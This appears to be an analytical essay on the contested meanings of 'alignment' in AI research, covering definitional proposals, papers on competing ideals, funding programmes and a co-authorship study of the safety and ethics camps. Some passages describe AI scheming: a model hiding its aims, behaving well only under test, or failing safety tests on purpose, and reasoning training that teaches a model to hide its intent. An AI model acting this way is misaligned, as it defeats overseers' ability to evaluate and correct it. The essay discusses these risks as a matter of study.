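The White House accord commits companies to monitoring their models' "alignment" but does not define the word. Researchers had been trying to sort out its meanings for years. Some wanted to reserve it for one problem or replace it with new words. Others studied who benefits from the confusion, or whether the problems the word covers conflict with one another.

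### Two attempts to split the word

In 2022, David Krueger complained that people who worried about AI used "alignment" in three ways. They could mean getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to *try* to do what we want, or everything a community does to stop AI from causing human extinction.

Krueger wanted to keep the word "alignment" for getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want, which Christiano calls "intent alignment". A definition that also covered getting them to succeed would include most AI research. Using "alignment" for all work to prevent extinction suggests that only alignment could prevent it, though a treaty that kept companies from building dangerous systems might do so without aligning any AI. In a later post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he added that aligned systems could still lead to disaster if they served companies that care more about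 profit than about people, or a small group that seizes power.

People who replied to the 2022 note disagreed on a remedy. One wanted to restore the original broad meaning of "alignment". Another suggested renaming the Alignment Forum after "AIdontkilleveryoneism". A third expected any replacement term to lose force as it spread, and warned that people might eventually use even "catastrophic risk" for dozens of deaths instead of millions. California's SB 53 has since set its threshold for "catastrophic risk" in the dozens.

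In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong proposed two new words: "aimability", for getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", for working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. An AI that finds dissidents for a dictator exactly as ordered would be a success of aimability and a failure of goalcraft. The contributor said that calling both "alignment" was like using one word for designing car engines and programming satellite navigation, two jobs that each require little knowledge of the other.

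Respondents to the contributor's informal Twitter polls split about evenly between the two meanings. The contributor feared that researchers would drift towards aimability, where they can improve a metric and publish the result, and that the choice of goals would be left to someone unscrupulous. Readers doubted that the new words would catch on. One thought "goalcraft" sounded like fantasy fiction, and another said that "inner" and "outer alignment" already made the same distinction.

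### Six problems under one name

In *The problem with the word alignment*, Grietzer and Jha (2024) listed six problems that at least some people call "the alignment problem". They worked at the AI Objectives Institute, which aims to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. One reader tried to match each problem with an existing, narrower name.

| Problem | Narrower name the reader suggested |
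|---|---|
| Preventing AI agents from taking over | "AInotkilleveryoneism" |
| Making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people | Interpretability |
| Making AI good at solving problems as specified | None, or perhaps "AI safety" |
| Making AI strengthen human agency instead of eroding it | None needed, because good long-term effects would include it |
| Getting AI agents to learn what humans value | Value alignment or technical alignment |
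| Ensuring that AI has good long-term effects on society | None |

Grietzer and Jha think the single name hides people's theories about how these problems are related. Many mainstream researchers count it as progress on alignment when a model completes its tasks more reliably. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover may dismiss the same work as an attempt to pass off more capable AI as safer. To get further, each side would have to explain how more reliable systems make a takeover more or less likely, but neither has to do so while both call their work alignment.

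They also criticise a view they call the Berkeley Model, after work at Stuart Russell's research centre. On this view, advanced AI agents will try to take over unless they have human values. The central task is therefore to teach them those values, and somebody else can decide which ones. Grietzer and Jha reply that the training method may affect which goals an AI can learn. For example, people who compare pairs of answers can easily teach a model to be polite. Teaching it to leave users free to make up their own minds over several years would be much harder, because no single answer shows whether it does. If Grietzer and Jha are right, this is also a problem for the split between aimability and goalcraft, because a developer can't perfect the aiming first and choose the goal afterwards.

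They add that learning human values is neither clearly necessary nor clearly sufficient for safety. People treat their friends well without knowing everything those friends care about, and a machine could understand human values without caring about them. One reader suspected that this misrepresented the Berkeley Model. The suspicion is reasonable, since a robot in the game Russell's group designed can be useful while still unsure what the human wants.

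Another reader defended "alignment" as a broad label by comparing it with "ethics", which covers both theories of moral language and rules for allocating donated organs. The comparison works only if specialists know which part of the field they work on. A company may well call a model aligned after training it to follow instructions, whereas nobody who writes rules for organ donation claims to have solved ethics.

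### "Alignment" as an empty signifier

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compared "alignment" to the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier. They summarized Laclau as arguing that each group supplies its own meaning for such a term, and that this helps to maintain the dominant order. Few people object to aligning AI with human values as long as nobody specifies which values or whose.

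That can last only while the idea stays abstract. To train a model, a developer has to collect data and decide what to ask the people who rate its answers. Kirk and colleagues propose that developers report two decisions. They can ask about quality in general or about named traits such as honesty, and they can define their terms or let the raters interpret them. Existing research gives examples of all four combinations:

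| | General quality | Named traits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers define the terms** | Raters choose the best summary, following detailed guidelines | Raters judge how helpful an answer is, after a video and detailed instructions |
| **Raters interpret the terms** | Internet users choose the better of two chatbots' answers | Testers look for harmful responses and decide for themselves what "harmful" means |

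The choice affects how developers should treat disagreement. If two raters disagree about whether an answer is harmful, a developer who has defined harm will assume one of them made a mistake, but a developer who wants to record a range of opinions will keep both ratings. Kirk and colleagues point to a paper that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses how to cope with the resulting "noise".

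They do not rank the four approaches, but they warn that leaving terms undefined does not guarantee diversity. The raters are often a few American contractors or whichever internet users happen to be interested.

Their examples also weaken the comparison with an empty signifier. Detailed guidelines and training videos give a word a precise meaning within one project, and only the slogan the projects share is empty. The framework is also of little use to people who worry about AI takeover, because it classifies data from raters, and these people worry about what a model would do when nobody is rating it.

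### Glosslighting

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, think "alignment" causes trouble because it has several meanings at once. Most words have related senses, which is usually harmless, but the ambiguity becomes strategic when a speaker can gain from one sense and deny having meant it. They call the form they find in AI "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A glosslighter uses a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning, then retreats to the technical meaning when challenged.

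In public discussion, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but in a research paper it may mean only that training raised a score that predicts raters' preferences. A company could therefore tell its customers that a model is aligned with human values and, if the model later does harm, say that it meant only the score.

In a footnote, LaCroix and colleagues distinguish glosslighting from the use of an empty signifier, a term whose meaning is indeterminate. A glosslighter needs at least two fairly definite meanings in order to retreat from one to the other. A boundary object can also have definite meanings, so it differs from glosslighting in how people use it.

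| | What the word means | What people do with it | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty signifier | Nothing fixed | Unite behind it | Supporters can't name anything that would count as failure |
| Strategic polysemy | Several definite things | Gain from one sense and answer only for another | A broad claim, followed by a narrow defence |
| Boundary object | Something loose in common use and precise within each group | Work together through it | Data, tests or methods that pass between groups |

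The same word can fit different rows depending on where it is used. Researchers on the Alignment Forum exchanged results under the heading of "alignment", while a company's use of the word in advertising might be strategic polysemy.

LaCroix and colleagues are inconsistent about whether strategic polysemy requires intent. They first describe it as a case where the speaker "does intend to communicate distinct senses of a word". This is compatible with their later statement that "strategic" does not imply a conscious intention to deceive, because someone who makes a pun intends both meanings and deceives nobody. But the first description excludes speakers who sincerely mean only one thing, and the paper later includes them if the misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

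Their argument is stronger if it does not assume that researchers intended to mislead the public. They hold researchers responsible for the public's misunderstanding because it is predictable and because anyone who borrows an everyday word could have invented a new one. In their view, scare quotes and footnotes do not remove this responsibility. Krueger, who takes extinction much more seriously than they do, noticed a similar effect without accusing anyone of planning it. The confusions about alignment that he lists in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* all make the situation look better than it is.

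But if the charge doesn't require intent, it applies to a great many people. It could include Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote openly that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group. What a speaker can foresee also changes over time. In 2014 neither Russell nor MIRI had much reason to expect that companies would sell "aligned" products, but a company that uses the word in 2026 can easily find out how its customers understand it.

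A critic who accuses a particular company of exploiting the word "alignment" needs evidence that the company made the broad claim and later fell back on the narrow one. LaCroix and colleagues explain how developers could exploit the gap between the two meanings, but in their discussion of "alignment" they don't name a developer who did.

They also suggest plainer wording for journalists and policymakers. Instead of "alignment", a researcher could describe how closely a model's output matches the preferences of its developers or users, or just refer to a bug. This wording is clearer, but it leaves out what the model is aiming at, so it would not cover the shopper who buys oranges only while H is watching. LaCroix and colleagues may not mind losing that part of the meaning, since they regard superintelligence as speculative, but it is the most important part for researchers who fear a takeover.

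### Three ideals that may compete

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) gave the most detailed account of how the meanings conflict. They presented it in *Position*, a paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference; Tushita Jha had also worked on the list of six problems. Alignment is a relation between two things, so the three co-authors ask what a researcher wants to align, and with what, and they find three ideals.

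| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developer's intentions | A model ignores half of an instruction |
| Social judiciousness | AI as people use it in real settings | A standard from outside, such as fairness | A video service gets more clicks by making its users more hostile to each other |
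| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable AI | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | An AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

Jha and colleagues classify InstructGPT under task reliability. The video service would succeed by that standard, since it does what its developer wants.

Researchers who share an ideal can still disagree about what to align. One study found that commercial face recognition systems, including IBM's, were racially biased. More varied training data might correct this. But IBM had also tested face recognition with the New York police, and people who object to how the police use such systems may not want them to work better. Someone who looks only at the model would see the new data as an improvement, while someone who looks at the model together with the police might disagree.

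The takeover avoidance definition is too loose. Under it, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This wording doesn't mention takeover and could include a video service designed to be addictive.

Jha and colleagues think the ideals of alignment can exclude each other as well as differ, just as an object can't be both red all over and green all over. Part of their argument is that some systems do harm because they are bad at a task, like a program that learns shallow or biased associations from police data, while others do harm because they are good at one. Takeover is the second kind of harm, since an incompetent AI could not manage it. Making a model more competent might therefore reduce the first kind of harm and increase the second.

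### How a fix for false statements could do harm

Their main example is "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false or invented statements. Suppose a model invents court cases when lawyers ask it for precedents. Someone who cares about social judiciousness wants to stop this, because people may believe the inventions and repeat them. Someone who cares about takeover avoidance might object, for these reasons:

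1. Correcting the problem may make the model more competent in general and give it a more accurate picture of the world.
2. That picture may include its own situation, such as whether developers are testing it.
3. A model with bad aims could use this knowledge to behave well during tests, or to fail on purpose so that its developers underestimate it.

On this view, developers should reduce hallucination only if they also take specific countermeasures against scheming.

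The argument is plausible, but much depends on the method. Jha and colleagues treat measures against hallucination as a group, although three ways of dealing with the invented cases could have quite different effects:

| Method | Effect on the lawyers | Possible effect on takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to recognise what it does not know | They see fewer invented cases | Higher, because the model knows more about itself |
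| Let the model search a database of real cases | They see fewer invented cases | Slightly higher, because the model has more information |
| Have a separate program delete any case that is not in the database | They see fewer invented cases | Almost none, because the model itself has not changed |

These effects are predictions that an experiment might contradict. But if the third method works as well as the others, people who care about either ideal could support it.

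Jha and colleagues also argue that the ideals lead people to check different things. Although "everything the AI does is something we want" is logically equivalent to "the AI does nothing that we don't want", a developer can check whether a model solves 500 maths problems but can't list every unwanted thing it might do. Training can therefore improve the results that developers measure while making something else worse. As an example, Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had better results in mathematics but hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test called PersonQA.

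That case also weakens their main example. If a model can hallucinate more as it becomes more capable, a developer may be able to improve accuracy without adding much dangerous competence.

They have a better example in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can train a model not to write anything offensive or alarming in that reasoning, which improves the model by the standard of task reliability. But OpenAI found that this kind of training can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach a model "to hide its intent", which makes a takeover harder to prevent. The conflict is much more direct than with hallucination, because making the model look better causes the harm.

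### Whether the ideals mostly converge

Jha and colleagues find the objection that such conflicts are rare more plausible than the claim that alignment is a single ideal. They agree that some work serves several ideals at once. For example, developers can filter harmful material out of training data without making a model much less useful, and outside evaluators can look for both unreliable behaviour and signs that a model works against people's interests.

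They reply that even evaluations vary widely. An official overseeing an audit might order a test of whether a model can copy itself when the real concern is discrimination. They add that anyone who thinks the ideals are broadly complementary needs a positive argument, and that they have not found one in the published literature.

The audit illustrates confusion more than competition. A company can run both tests, and passing one does not make the other harder to pass. Both sides also need to give a positive argument, since a few possible conflicts do not show that conflict is common.

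Jha and colleagues offer no measurements that would settle this. They answer, reasonably, that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure a trade-off between them. They suggest that others study how often methods for reducing hallucination increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, and whether models that know more about their own situation become better at failing safety tests on purpose. A researcher could start by reducing hallucination in copies of one model by different methods, then giving every copy the same tests for scheming.

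Jha and colleagues reject a single unifying ideal because a step towards one of the three ideals can be a step away from another. That shows a conflict between methods, but it leaves open whether a finished system could satisfy all three. Even frequent conflicts would not prove that the ideals exclude each other, as red and green do. A heart drug may damage the kidneys, but doctors still count both organs as part of a patient's health and look for a better drug.

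They also argue that the disagreement is partly about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so in their view researchers who prefer another ideal must find takeover implausible. This goes too far, because someone may think a takeover quite likely and still work on discrimination, either because they know more about it or because it is hurting people now.

Jha and colleagues want major conferences to have separate submission tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of alignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had recommended nearly the opposite for AI safety, with researchers on every kind of harm publishing in the same places. Specialist reviewers would know the relevant methods, but they would have fewer chances to notice when one group proposes a solution that another group considers a problem.

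### Whether narrower names helped

Jha and colleagues also recommend more specific terms. They suggest "preference alignment" for experiments on whether a present-day model has something like preferences, and whether these are desirable. A sceptic could then deny that language models have preferences without also having to argue about takeover.

Earlier narrow terms soon lost their narrow meanings. In 2022 Krueger recommended "intent alignment" in Christiano's sense, which only requires the AI to try to do what its operator wants, but in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* he explains the term as "the AI behaves as intended". A translation app that tries to translate a word correctly and gets it wrong meets Christiano's definition but not the later one.

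The meaning of "control" changed even more. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* notes that Christiano used it in 2016 to mean keeping AI from competently pursuing the wrong thing. Other researchers later used "AI control" for precautions intended to work even if an AI has bad aims.

Names can also carry assumptions that people come to regret. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls that people used to divide the field into "short-term" and "long-term safety". The division grouped research on fairness with research on preventing self-driving cars from crashing, although the two had little in common, and implied that any risk of extinction was far away. The name "AInotkilleveryoneism" is hard to misunderstand, but one reader of Grietzer and Jha objected that journalists would not take a danger with that name seriously.

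"Alignment" was supposed to be more precise than "safety". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a researcher who still prefers "alignment" expects to need a replacement soon, because the word is losing its precision on "the semantic treadmill". People with other aims will have the same reasons to adopt any new word that becomes popular.

It is unclear how many researchers use any of these names, but "intent alignment" cleared up one misunderstanding by letting Christiano discuss his problem without seeming to include the question of what people ought to value. Wei Dai's worry that the remaining problems would look less important remained, because it did not depend on the name. Mainstream researchers and those who fear a takeover would still disagree about whether reliable products make the world safer. Krueger asks how aligned an AI has to be before it is "aligned enough", and says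 that nobody knows.

Companies have little reason to give up a word that customers and officials like, so officials may do better to ask for details than wait for new terms. Jha and colleagues complain that the EU AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but does not distinguish between the ideals when it deals with audits, although tests for bias and self-copying need different methods. The White House accord has the same gap. An auditor could begin by asking each company whether it monitors the model alone or the product as people use it, and whose intentions the system has to match.

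## Whether shared terms brought communities together

A loose term can be useful even if nobody agrees on its meaning, as long as people use it to cooperate. Grant programmes are a good place to look for such cooperation because funders have to tell applicants what their terms cover. Co-authorship records are also evidence, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

### Grants for "robust and beneficial" AI

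In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". It explained the phrase by adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which leaves open who "we" are. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

The letter's early signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Their agreement persuaded Elon Musk to give $10 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Musk said that leading researchers were "saying that AI safety is important", although the letter's recommendation was about robust and beneficial systems. The loose wording probably helped raise the money, because a letter about human extinction would have attracted fewer signatures from industry.

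The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals was almost as broad as the letter. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed any project that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial instead of more capable. The suggested topics included proving that software meets its specification, autonomous weapons, privacy and how "a low-employment society" could flourish. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

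The institute also had a narrower aim, which was to prioritize research that would still help if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time. But applicants could work on a present-day problem if solving it was likely to be a first step toward that aim. A computer scientist could therefore win a grant without believing in superintelligence, much as an amateur collector could fill in Grinnell's labels without having a view on evolution.

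Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams won grants. The winners included MIRI researchers, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, an economist at Stanford and a group studying human control of weapons. The Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million in awards, though its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently made risks from AI one of its priorities, contributed $1,186,000 of this. It judged that the selection panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. It also heard from applicants who could not tell from the broad wording which research was eligible.

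These grants are better evidence of shared funding than of shared work. The teams had separate projects, and the call discouraged them from passing money on to other institutions. One exception was the grant to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, which proposed three workshops for people studying different parts of the problem because they were "often unaware of efforts in complementary fields". So some of the separation that researchers now complain about already existed in 2015. The programme's reach was also limited, since neither the call's examples nor the projects highlighted in the announcement included discrimination.

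### A government funder joins in

In its 2015 call, the institute warned that projects suited to its grants would generally not suit the US National Science Foundation (NSF), because it wanted to fund work too speculative or long-term for ordinary funders. In 2023 the NSF issued a safety programme of its own, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, together with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money.

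According to the programme's synopsis, safety requires more than accuracy. Developers must make sure that systems are "robust to extreme events" and monitor them for "anomalous and unsafe behavior". An engineer who wants robots to cope with icy roads can use this definition, and so can someone who worries that a superintelligence might behave well at first and later stop.

The two funders also described the programme differently. Open Philanthropy gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million and filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The NSF's stated aim, in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, was for advances in AI to go "hand in hand with user safety". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that the money went to 11 projects, including work on learning algorithms that take safety into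 account.

Of the funding cases, this one most resembles the Berkeley museum. Each funder had its own category for the work, and a single call for proposals served both. But Open Philanthropy paid for part of the programme, and the NSF might have accepted its $5 million for the same research under the heading of "reliability".

The definition also left some people out. Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified black applicants at the same rate every day. Under the definition, nothing extreme or anomalous has happened. A researcher studying the program could argue that this is "unsafe behavior", but would find it easier to apply elsewhere.

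### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute kept the word "alignment" for its main research fund after dropping "safety" from its name. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including money from OpenAI and Microsoft, and had made its first 60 grants. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the original backers, so the fund brought a government together with competing companies.

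The fund focuses on getting advanced AI to act as intended and keeping it under human control. It invited applications from cryptographers, complexity theorists, economists and cognitive scientists. Their methods are very different, but the fund asks them all to work on much the same problem.

| Programme | Money | Central wording | Who could take part | Who had difficulty fitting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
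| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $6.5 million to about $7 million for 37 teams | "Robust and beneficial" | Computer scientists, lawyers, economists, philosophers | People whose main aim was more capable AI |
| NSF and partners, 2023 | $10.9 million for 11 projects | "Safe" systems, robust to extreme events | Engineers and machine learning researchers | People studying routine discrimination |
| UK Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million; 60 grants at first | "Alignment" and control | Technical researchers from many disciplines | People studying the social effects of AI already in use |

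Both later programmes covered fewer subjects than the first, perhaps because the field had grown rather than because people disagreed. In 2015 hardly any funders supported the field, and a small field needs most of the people who want to join it. Once there were more applicants and more money, funders could specialise.

The three programmes connected people who fear an AI takeover with mainstream computer scientists, but none connected them with people who study discrimination. On this evidence, the terms "safety" and "alignment" linked only some communities, which a study of just one pair of groups could easily miss.

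### A report by people who disagree

The International AI Safety Report is a harder test because its authors had to agree on a text. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD.

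The International AI Safety Report avoided some arguments by limiting its subject to "general-purpose AI", so it did not have to settle what counts as AI safety in general. It sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the 2025 edition, "malfunctions" covered both bias and loss of control. An author who thought loss of control was science fiction could accept this arrangement, since it didn't rank the two. The report also made no policy recommendations.

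Where they disagreed about facts, they wrote the disagreement down. The 2025 edition records that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. Diplomats who use constructive ambiguity leave such disagreements out of the text. Resolution 242, for example, doesn't mention that its supporters disagreed about what "territories" meant.

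The second edition, in February 2026, kept the three groups of risks and continued to record disagreements, such as the one among economists over how far AI will reduce employment. But part of the agreement on scope came from narrowing the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities and dropping the separate section on bias.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, complained that the first edition largely neglected bias and fairness. This was too harsh, since the first edition had a section on bias, but the complaint fits the second edition better.

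### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's main contribution is a network study of AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to select the 6,442 about either subject. They classed a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609).

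In a network linking 4,564 authors who had written papers together, 83.1% of the ties joined two people from the same camp. The network left out anyone with only one paper in the collection. The separate figures for each camp imply that about 47% of all ties joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers and 17% joined one of each. If people had picked co-authors without regard to camp, about half the ties would have been between camps.

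The gap is large, but part of it comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. An author's label depends on the keywords in that author's papers. A joint paper's keywords count towards the labels of both its authors, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever they think about AI. Under this scheme, someone who has written only safety papers can't have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics at the same time.

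Every tie between the two fields must therefore involve someone who has used both vocabularies. The network had 2,328 such authors, just over half the total. That is a surprisingly large share for two fields in a "schism", although an author can use a word from each list without having much interest in either subject.

Roytburg and Miller showed that the pattern is not a coincidence by comparing their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. This comparison does not remove the problem with the labels, because shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels.

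The same comparison weakens their claim that contact between the camps depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair of authors from opposite camps, then counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
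| Chains through the top 1% after removing 100 leading authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs joined within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A few people connect the two camps, but they have so many co-authors that they would connect almost any two groups in this network. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the chains through the top 1% vanish once they remove 100 authors, but this also happens with shuffled labels. Another test gives better evidence that these people matter. When the 400 best-connected authors were removed, the share of ties within a single camp rose from 83.1% to 90.7%.

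The membership of the "safety" camp is also uncertain. Silva found that her classification agreed closely with theirs on ethics. Their safety category was broader because it included work on robustness and explainability, and many of the people in it may never have worried about extinction.

### What co-authorship leaves out

Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence about citations, but it measures only co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller chose this measure because, they argue, co-authorship shows full engagement with another person's research, whereas people cite papers for many reasons. This is a fair reason to study co-authorship, but if an ethics researcher tested a safety team's method on a hiring program and cited the team, the study's network would not include that connection.

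Co-authorship networks can miss cooperation that happens through boundary objects. Such a network for the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology would have shown zoologists writing with other zoologists but left out the trappers, who cooperated with them through specimens. To find similar cooperation in AI, researchers would have to follow datasets, tests and methods from one group to the other.

Silva's figures on publication venues give partial evidence of whether shared terms brought the communities together. About two-thirds of the ethics papers she counted appeared at mainstream machine learning and language conferences, and the share at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. Safety and ethics researchers were thus increasingly publishing at the same events. This evidently didn't lead them to use each other's concepts, since only 8.8% of the safety papers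 used the vocabulary of ethics.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the culture of one camp from the inside in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe an "epistemic community" that shares moral convictions as well as claims to knowledge, and draws on effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

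On this account, members of the community shared much more than the name "AI safety". A student could find the subject through a forum, get advice on a career in it and enter a competition judged by people with the same worries. These activities would tie members closely together but give them little reason to meet researchers who study discrimination. Much of this activity happened outside universities, so conference papers record only some of it. But a study of one community can't show how its members compare with ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and career networks.

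### Never joined, or joined and then parted

Two histories could have produced the network that Roytburg and Miller found. Safety and ethics researchers may never have worked together much, and the words they shared did nothing to change that. Or they may have cooperated under a loose heading, then separated when they discovered that they wanted different things. Only the second history would support the view that loose terms hide disagreements that later split a field, because in the first there was no united field to split.

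Roytburg and Miller's network can't be used to distinguish between these histories, because it combines six years of papers and the earliest is from 2020, five years after the Future of Life Institute's letter. The Hastings Center's proposal fits the first history better, but it is one applicant's description of the problem it wanted funding to solve.

Even yearly figures could be misleading. Suppose that researchers formed 100 ties in 2016, of which 20 crossed between the camps, and 1,000 ties in 2025, of which 100 crossed. The share of crossing ties would have halved, from 20% to 10%, even though their number grew fivefold and no existing collaborations ended. The share would have fallen because newcomers mostly worked within one camp or the other. This is a realistic worry, given how quickly the number of safety papers in Silva's sample grew.

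A better study would follow the same people from about 2015. If those who once wrote with the other camp stopped doing so, the field split. If they continued but newcomers wrote only within their own camp, the field grew apart without existing collaborators falling out. Interviews would help establish why collaborations ended, since people also lose touch with co-authors when they change jobs.

### Whether the camps should unite

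Roytburg and Miller believe the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They want conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They suggest that safety researchers' methods for looking inside models could help ethics researchers audit them, and that methods for involving the public could help safety researchers decide which human values to use. They also want shared benchmarks, which might test both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly.

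Jha and colleagues call these proposals premature. A network showing that two groups seldom work together doesn't establish whether their aims conflict. They argue that some attempts to make models more accurate reduce one kind of harm but make another more likely. If so, the two camps may have good reasons to choose different projects. Researchers would have to work out what each camp wants before judging whether a merger would help.

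The objection is stronger against some of the proposals than others. An ethics researcher can borrow a method for looking inside models without taking any view about AI takeover. Two groups can also run the same test on the same model, as the safety institutes' network has done across countries, without sharing an aim. Treating alignment as "a unified property", as Roytburg and Miller wish to do, is more difficult. Suppose one model resists 99% of attacks but works noticeably worse for speakers of African American English, while another treats speakers equally but resists only 90%. A benchmark that reports both results lets each camp use the one it cares about. Combining them into a single score requires deciding how many successful attacks count as much as one unfair answer, and the two camps have no agreed way to do that.
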